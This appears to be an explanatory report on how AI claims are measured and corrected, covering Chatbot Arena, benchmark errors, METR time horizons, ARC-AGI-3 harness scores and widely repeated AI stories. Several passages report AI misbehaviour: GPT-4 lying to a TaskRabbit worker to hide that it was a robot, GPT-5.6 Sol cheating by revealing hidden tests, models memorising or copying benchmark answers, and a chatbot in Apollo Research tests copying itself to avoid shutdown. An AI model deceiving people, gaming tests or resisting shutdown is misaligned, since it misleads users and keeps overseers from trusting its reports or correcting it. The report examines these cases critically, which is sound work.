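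In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The gap is well within the margin of error, so a company could gain those places by luck alone. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. A company that sells the better version misleads nobody about that difference, but the site didn't guarantee that customers could use the version on the leaderboard.

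The live test gives a better idea of the size of the effect than the paper's simulations. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. It is well established that Meta entered private versions and was free to hide their scores, but the number of points it gained from them has to be inferred because the researchers couldn't see those scores.

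The organisers' own decisions also affected the record. They officially listed 47 of the site's 243 public models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had, without notice, almost stopped appearing in battles. Of those 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. Removing models can make the remaining scores less reliable, because the Bradley–Terry method needs a chain of contests to link every model with every other. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A company with plenty of this data could therefore climb the ranking without making a generally better model.

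Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They disclose this and count Cohere's own private entries in the results. Their interest also helps explain how the problem came to light. In November 2024 they asked the organisers why one of their models appeared so seldom, a question that someone without a model on the leaderboard would have had no reason to ask. In the discussion that followed, they learned that other companies were testing in private.

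Having outsiders fix the list of tasks in advance prevents this kind of selection. In the First Proof test, mathematicians set ten problems, so when OpenAI claimed six solutions, everyone could see that four were missing. Visitors to Chatbot Arena saw one score from Meta and could not know about the 26 others.

### The allegations about OpenAI's economic research

The evidence is much thinner in the case of OpenAI's economists. In December 2025 WIRED reported that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy. The report, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, relied on four people who spoke anonymously. They said this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research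 That Paints AI in a Bad Light*, one of those who left, the data scientist Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the team was in effect working as the company's advocacy arm.

OpenAI denies the charge and says it has only widened the team's scope. In eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, a spokesperson says the work covers possible disruptions as well as benefits. The article also reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that he was finding it hard to publish on every subject he cared about.

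People who resign over a dispute give one side of it, and anonymous sources are hard to assess. But Cunningham made his complaint under his own name and had worked on the research. The matter would be settled by a finished study that the company refused to release, or by a list of the projects its economists had started, which outsiders could compare with the published papers. These reports identify no such study. It is therefore reasonable to suspect selection, and if it did happen, it probably made the economic risks look smaller than the company's own evidence suggested.

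The company's critics could be right about selection even if nobody ever banned a paper. An economist who expects a long argument over a study of job losses may choose to study productivity instead. An auditor looking for unpublished studies would then find nothing, because the study of job losses was never done.

### What the Transparency Index measures

It is easier to measure how much AI developers do not disclose than to find out why. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and how they make them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that ten developers averaged 37 in the first edition, in October 2023. The project then asked companies to submit reports on each of its 100 indicators. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency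 Index* (2025) reports that the average has since fallen to 40.

These averages aren't directly comparable over time, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Part of the fall may come from a harder test and a different group of companies. The edition's account of what companies leave out is more useful. Developers usually disclose test results on abilities and risks, but they are much less open about their methods, whether outsiders took part, how someone else could repeat the tests, and how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Readers would need these details to notice selection.

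According to the theory of unravelling, if customers assumed the worst about every gap in disclosure, the companies with the best practices would disclose everything and the others would have to follow. But in the index, the five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, all finished in the middle of the ranking. The report suggests that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. We would expect this if customers seldom penalise companies for withholding information. Readers of the index can't tell whether a company with a low score is hiding bad results or didn't run the tests.

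### Anthropic's ratings of its own automation

For some claims about AI, all the evidence is inside the company making the claim. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from within the companies. The argument is sound, but it means the public has to rely on figures chosen by people with a stake in the answer.

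In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its own research and development. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make these ratings.

A model that rates work by models of its own family might be too generous. If it were equally generous in both months, it would inflate both figures but would be unlikely to produce such a steep rise by itself. A change between the two dates in the rating model, or in how staff described their tasks, could produce part of the rise. Deciding who "led" the work also takes more judgement than counting lines of code. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the much lower figure for leading the work is a reason not to read the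 80% as the share of research that Claude does alone.

Nobody has shown that Anthropic selected these figures to suit itself. It could have reasons to lean either way, since rapid automation impresses investors but worries regulators. Because the company disclosed who did the rating, readers know which part of the method to doubt. They can't tell how large the error is, because they have neither the list of tasks nor the measures that Anthropic considered and dropped. An outsider with access to the company's records could draw a random sample of the tasks, have people rate them without seeing Claude's ratings, and publish how often the two sets agree.

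## Judging a benchmark score, and how long errors in benchmarks last

A benchmark's tasks may contain mistakes even when outsiders set the list so that a developer can't hide the ones its model failed. In 2026 researchers found serious mistakes in four widely quoted measures of AI ability. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro consist of programming tasks, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems. The "time horizon", produced by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is an estimate of the length of tasks a model can complete.

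| Measure | What was wrong | Published | Who found it, and when | What the finder needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests rejected correct programs, and models had seen some answers in training | August 2024 | OpenAI, February 2026 | Tasks, tests and answers (all public), many runs of a model, and at least six engineers per task |
| SWE-bench Pro | About 30% of the public tasks were broken | September 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 | The public tasks and tests, AI agents, and five engineers per suspicious task |
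| FrontierMath | 42% of problems had errors | November 2024 (hardest part July 2025) | Epoch AI, May and June 2026 | The secret problems and answers, AI models and human reviewers |
| METR's time horizons | A statistical setting distorted the estimates, and fixing it cut recent values by up to 20% | March 2025 | METR, March 2026 | The analysis code and data (both public), and statistical skill |

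The mistakes lasted between ten and eighteen months, long enough for developers to replace their best models several times. In every case, the main correction came from an organisation that had made or recommended the measure.

### Programming tasks that rejected correct answers

A SWE-bench task starts from a bug that programmers fixed in a public software project. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. It writes its own fix, which hidden tests then check. The project's programmers wrote those tests with one particular fix in mind, so a different fix may fail them even if it works just as well.

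OpenAI knew about this problem in 2024. It had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks from the 500. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one task, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers only one of the three faults that the tests check.

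The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and tasks that good models keep failing are more likely to be faulty. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. It left out the other 362, where reviewers would have been most likely to find the opposite fault, a test so lax that a wrong repair passes.

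OpenAI also found an error that raised scores. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't mention, but the model's written reasoning included details of that setting from the software's history. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of at least some tasks. The two errors therefore shifted the best score at the time, 80.9%, in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the score how far they cancel out.

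OpenAI advised developers to report results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, adopted the same benchmark for its public dashboard. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew its advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249.

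By then the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 tasks. Even if all 144 were among the 200 tasks that the agents identified as broken, the model must have passed the other 56. It may have guessed what some strict tests required, or written incomplete repairs that lax tests accepted. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

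OpenAI sells models tested on these benchmarks, so it benefits when people blame a model's failure on the test. In its first audit, OpenAI looked for bad tests only among tasks its own model had trouble with, so it was likely to find flaws that excused the model's failures. But it also published evidence that its models had memorised answers, and it withdrew its own recommendation. The tasks are public, so outsiders don't have to trust OpenAI's motives; any programmer can look up the "get_annotation" task and decide whether the test was fair.

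### Secret test sets

After these audits, OpenAI called for more benchmarks with privately written tasks, so the answers can't end up in training data. FrontierMath already worked this way. Its problems are original, and Epoch AI has published only twelve of them.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after human review Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of 50 problems and removed 7. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a model that solved every problem would have scored only 62%, and readers would have thought that it could not solve the rest. Epoch reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the corrected version shows a significant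 increase in AI's mathematical ability.

Outsiders other than OpenAI could not have found these errors, because they did not have the problems. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch discloses this, but it means that one of the companies being tested can see parts of the test that its rivals cannot.

Secrecy therefore protects a benchmark from memorisation, but it means that only the owner and the few people the owner lets in can look for faulty questions. Still, publishing the questions doesn't seem to get mistakes found sooner. Errors lasted about eighteen months in both SWE-bench Verified, which was public, and FrontierMath, which was secret. Looking for errors is expensive even when anyone can do it. OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks took at least 828 separate reviews by experienced engineers, and few outsiders would pay for that. Public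 questions did help afterwards, because other people could check OpenAI's audit, whereas they have to take Epoch's word for the 42% figure for FrontierMath.

Outsiders can learn from a small public sample that a secret test has many errors. If 42% of the problems are faulty and the owner publishes twelve at random, the chance that all twelve are sound is 0.58¹², or about one in 700. The sample must be random, because an owner who chooses the examples will naturally choose ones it has checked carefully. It also takes an expert to notice that a research-level problem has the wrong answer.

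Errors in hard tests are easy to overlook because everyone expects low scores. Physicists led by a group at Yale reviewed 250 answers that benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors, according to The News' *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. One model's score on the CritPt benchmark went from about 32% to 94.4%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the second covers only the 54 problems the physicists kept. While models were weak, experts had little reason to suspect the answer key when a model disagreed with it. OpenAI and Epoch both used AI models to find suspicious questions, which would have worked less well a few years earlier. Errors in the hardest tests may therefore remain until models have almost mastered those tests, and by then researchers need new ones.

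### METR's time horizons

METR gives models about 230 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work on its own.

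To calculate the horizon, METR assumes that a model's odds of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours are (*h* ÷ *t*)^β. Here *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of success. If *h* is eight hours and β is 1, the odds on a two-hour task are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. METR uses the values of *h* and β that best fit each model's results.

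Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation also included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, which succeed on most of METR's tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too long. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

Other choices that aren't mistakes matter more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR counted all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. It fell because the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks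 on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The 20% correction is small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is often a factor of two in either direction for a recent horizon. The human times are also uncertain, because when METR (2026) expanded the test in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. That month, one of the researchers behind the measure complained in a post on its limitations (METR, 2026) that many people overstate its precision.

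In June METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different values. The model often cheated, for example by submitting code that revealed the hidden tests. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

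METR considered none of these values reliable. A model that steals the answer may or may not have been able to do the task honestly, so the first method can understate its ability at the task and the second can overstate it. Publishing all three values was much more informative than publishing only the usual one. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. It says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

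METR published a new version of the measure on 20 November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Progress on automatically scored tasks continued at an exponential rate, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Also on 20 November, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than METR's charts suggest. METR agrees that its usual tasks are tidier than real jobs, so its chart can accurately show a long horizon even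 when AI gives disappointing results in an office.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A score can also mislead even when the tasks are sound. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of simple turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

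The difference came from the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% in this harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

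OpenAI had complained about the official harness five weeks earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI prefers rules under which its models do better, but its products do keep their earlier reasoning, and human players remember their plans between moves. ARC Prize also has a good reason for its rule, since a common harness makes models easier to compare. The 62.7% is therefore the right figure for comparing Astra with other models, while the 99.9% measures how well OpenAI's complete system plays these games.

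On its launch page, OpenAI gave the 99.9% and described the benchmark as saturated. Many outlets then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW did so in its launch coverage, as it later admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase. Careful reporting was possible on the first day because ARC Prize had published both the 62.7% and the 99.9%. Buntz (2026) put both results in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and the programmer Simon Willison explained the difference on his blog. Weeks later, an Entrepreneur column about how much harnesses change scores, *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*, gave only the 99.9%.

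Some of OpenAI's other figures changed after publication. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of the launch page and found five altered results. Astra's rate of invented answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and the FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points. That may be true, but a reader who saw the page only once could not have known that the figures had changed.

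The winner on ShellBench, a new test of everyday office and household tasks, depended on the harness. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness and lost to it in Claude Code, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

### The dispute over the word "AGI"

Some people took Astra's scores as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), very roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, had arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that people may look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, wrote that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that AGI had arrived, even though its president had praised Astra on OpenAI's launch page.

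In a 2026 essay in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues claimed that AI had already reached general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say Chen and colleagues relied largely on test results, including success at the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. In the longer version, they object that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the definition. They add that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on similar material.

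Better tests can partly address this objection. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games, and Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. But the games still have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most situations in life.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. They describe an experiment in which language models and people often reached the same verdicts on the reliability of news sources. When there was little evidence, the people became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models tended to stay confident. A benchmark that counted only the verdicts would not have shown this difference. A better benchmark could also measure confidence, but it would still measure only behaviour. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on the process behind the behaviour could therefore accept a perfect score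 and still doubt that the system is intelligent.

The other definitions in use also conflict. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Others define it as the ability to do a large share of economically useful work, or as broad success on tests. Two people could accept every score that Astra has received and still disagree about whether it is AGI because they define it differently. It would be more useful for them to argue about a narrower question, such as whether the next model can design an evaluation that METR's staff would use. METR can run that test again, and both people could accept the result without agreeing on whether the model is AGI.

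## Judging whether a correction has reached those who believed the error

When METR or Epoch AI corrects a benchmark, most researchers who use it will find out, because they go back to the same website for the next score. People who heard a claim about AI on television or from a colleague have no such reason to look again. Between 2023 and 2025, five well-known claims about AI needed correcting, and each correction reached some of the people who relied on the claim too late or not at all.

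### The rogue drone

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone trained to prefer destroying missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. In his account, as reported in PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, the drone attacked the operator when the operator refused a strike. After more training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate.

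The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, included the story in a summary on its website, and the press picked it up on Thursday 1 June. The next day the society added a notice to the page. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, a fact-check by the British charity Full Fact, quotes the notice as saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment", which the Air Force had never run.

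Outsiders had no data to examine, so detecting the error depended on people inside the Air Force, and the retraction came about as quickly as could be expected. Simon Willison, who had quoted the story on his blog, added an update directly below the quotation. *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test*, in The War Zone, also carries an update, and South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator* put the retraction in its headline. Anyone who followed a link to these pages after the retraction would have seen it.

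But many people had seen only a screenshot, which nobody can update. The tweet that Full Fact checked contained a screenshot of the society's summary, and PolitiFact was still addressing Instagram posts about the drone on 5 June. These posts show that the story was still circulating three days after its source withdrew it, but not how many people still believed it.

Hamilton retracted his claim that a simulated drone had attacked its operator, but said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that such an outcome was plausible. Someone who has fully accepted the correction believes that no such attack took place, and judges separately whether a system trained on a badly chosen reward might do something similar.

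### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Nobody retracted the most famous story about GPT-4, because what OpenAI published was true. The March 2023 system card described how the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring odd-job workers, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment.

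The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, had run the test. It published most of the exchange in *The TaskRabbit example*. The center told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and instructed it to hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a company that solves them for a fee. It gave the model a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as the model directed and described the screen to it in text.

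The worker opened the account without asking about robots. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed giving the puzzle to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced that idea with a note that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle and then, faced with another, asked the question about robots. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse, though nobody had told it to lie. After it lied, the worker gave it an answer, but the puzzle had expired by the time GPT-4 went to enter it, and the researcher stopped the test.

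The researchers began to supply the missing context in METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), dated 17 March, three days after the system card came out. That context didn't reach everyone who repeated the story. AI Incident Database's *Incident 498* describes the test without mentioning any human help. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on two American television programmes, one of them in autumn 2024, and again in the *New York Times*. In his version, GPT-4 went to TaskRabbit by itself. A passage from the journalist Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley*, quoted by thinkingaides in *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, calls the episode perhaps the "most frightening" of the risks OpenAI had disclosed, and also leaves out the help. *Time* did tell its readers that researchers had to nudge the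 model with a hint.

Quanta Magazine points out that Harari's account closely follows the system card, which did not mention the prompts or the researchers' interventions. A fact-checker who compared the two would have found no error. In such a case, a correction has to add missing information to a true statement, and people are much less likely to look for an addition than for a retraction.

Attempts to correct the story have introduced new mistakes. Quanta Magazine had to amend its essay four days after publication because it had wrongly described how people guided the model. The amended text still says that OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-4 its instructions, although the Alignment Research Center did. It also plays down the lie, on the grounds that a vision impairment is a statistically likely excuse for failing a CAPTCHA. That may explain why the model chose this excuse, but its written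 reasoning shows that it was looking for an excuse to hide what it was. Someone who concludes from the debunking that people scripted the whole exchange makes the opposite mistake, because people supplied the plan and the tools but GPT-4 came up with the lie.

The same thing may have happened again in July 2025, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience that a chatbot had learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server because it did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine traces the story to tests by Apollo Research, in which researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and planted an email explaining how it could copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, so he may have had a different test in mind. Either way, his audience heard about the behaviour but not the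 instructions that came before it.

### Two papers with MIT's name on them

On 10 April 2025 a cybersecurity programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the company Safe Security published a working paper on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". They attributed 2,272 of the 2,811 incidents they counted, or 80.83%, to criminal groups they described as using AI.

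The paper lists the number of attacks by each of eight of these groups, and the numbers add up to exactly 2,272, so the 80.83% is the share of attacks carried out by those eight groups. Any sign that a group had used AI for anything would add all its attacks to the total, including those that didn't involve AI.

The evidence about the gangs was also weak. The references for four of them are advisories from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware*, notes that none of the cited CISA advisories mentions AI. Those four gangs account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, and without them the share falls from 81% to 20%. The reference for a fifth gang, Akira, is a web page with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title, and 2025 is after the period in question.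 Without Akira's 314 attacks as well, the share falls to 9%.

Anyone could have done these sums in April, but able critics don't read every working paper, and the figure meanwhile reached people who had no reason to doubt it. On 11 September Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers of a security news site that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". In the same month Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial intelligence used in 80% of ransomware attacks*, repeated the figure in his title and linked to the paper. Attacks "attributed to groups that use AI" were now described as "powered by AI", a change already made in the paper's own summary.

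In late October the security researcher Kevin Beaumont publicly attacked the paper. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, ridiculed its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT's business school removed the paper within days and, as Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports, gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. The error had stood for more than six months, nearly all of that time before anyone influential examined the paper.

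Removing a paper is a poor way to correct people who have already read about it. Readers who follow an old link to a missing file learn that it has gone, but not that the count was wrong or what a better figure might be. Critics can also overstate the correction. In a passage reprinted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". He cited records from companies that investigate attacks, which mostly show stolen passwords and unrepaired equipment. These records are good evidence that AI was not behind most attacks, but they don't show that no criminal was using it. In August 2025, Anthropic had reported catching one who used Claude to write ransomware and sell it.

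A second MIT paper exaggerated what AI could do for science. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics, posted a study of a company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study*, he claimed that scientists given an AI tool discovered 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work.

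According to *Radiologists use AI to automate tasks, not jobs*, a computer scientist with experience in materials science questioned parts of the research in January 2025, and Acemoglu and Autor alerted MIT. The university investigated confidentially. On 16 May it announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's removal from the preprint site and from consideration at a leading journal.

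Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two of the institutions that relied on the paper in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, cited it in a report of 27 March 2025, and the European Central Bank cited it on 1 April. Both citations came after the first serious doubts about the paper but before the public heard of any. The staff who wrote these documents could not have known of the doubts, and anyone who reads the documents today will still see the paper's findings unless someone has amended the text.

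MIT had a reason to keep quiet, since an accusation of misconduct can end a student's career and the university needed time to establish whether it was true. It had less reason to withhold a notice that it was reviewing the data, which would have accused nobody and could have kept the figures out of a briefing for Congress. MIT also never published an account of what was wrong with the data, so outsiders know only that they should ignore the study. Its flaws are not evidence that AI is useless to scientists.

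### A correction with mistakes of its own

A flawed correction can become as popular as the claim it attacks. In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer. They tested the models on puzzles that can be made steadily larger, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks but failed completely beyond a certain number. Many commentators concluded that the models could not reason at all.

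Within days, Alex Lawsen of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus named as first author. People who thought Apple had underrated the models shared it eagerly. One of its objections, which was correct and serious, was that Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of a puzzle. This was another of Apple's puzzles, which involves ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain rules, and it has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

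The reply also argued that the models had failed at the Tower of Hanoi only because they ran out of tokens to write the answer. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255. At roughly ten tokens a move, that is about 2,550 tokens, and the models had some 64,000. The reply reached a far larger total by squaring the number of moves, as though a model had to rewrite the whole list after each move. The objection would be sound for fifteen disks, which take 32,767 moves and more than 300,000 tokens. But the models were already failing at around eight to ten disks, where the answer fit well within the limit.

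Lawsen soon explained in a blog post that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained errors, but his explanation did not spread as far as the reply. In July, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by a group of researchers in Spain, presented the reply as the leading defence of the models. The researchers also reran the disputed tests, which neither side had done. The models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the tests included only puzzles that have a solution. On the Tower of Hanoi they still had trouble at about eight disks, even when they could work through the moves in stages. Apple was therefore wrong about the river puzzles and largely right about the tower, at least for the models of early 2025. Someone who had read only the Apple paper or only the reply would have been misled about one of the two puzzles.

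### How much later repetition to expect

These episodes are famous partly because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often corrections fail. Two larger studies are better evidence of the obstacles.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 news stories that fact-checking organisations had judged true or false and that some three million people had shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. People were 70% more likely to share a false story than a true one. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and rarely reached more than 1,000, while the most widely spread 1% of false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so the difference came from people. The researchers found that the false stories were more novel, which probably made them more tempting to share.

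People can pass on a story without believing it, and fact-checkers don't choose stories at random. The result still bears on corrections, because a correction is usually less novel than the claim it replaces. For example, a report that no drone killed anyone interests only some of the people who heard the claim that a drone killed its operator.

Experts, too, often cite a study without mentioning that other researchers failed to repeat its result. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) examined published studies in psychology, economics and general science that others had tried to repeat. Studies whose results couldn't be repeated had averaged about 16 more citations a year than those whose results could. Even after the failure was public, only 12% of the papers citing such a study mentioned it. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original wrong, but readers would want to know about it. In a separate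 analysis of 98 psychology articles, von Hippel (2022) estimated that a failed repeat cut later citations by only 5% to 9%, too little to distinguish from no effect. Scholars copy references from one another much as people in an information cascade copy decisions, and journalists copied the figure for DeepSeek's training cost in the same way.

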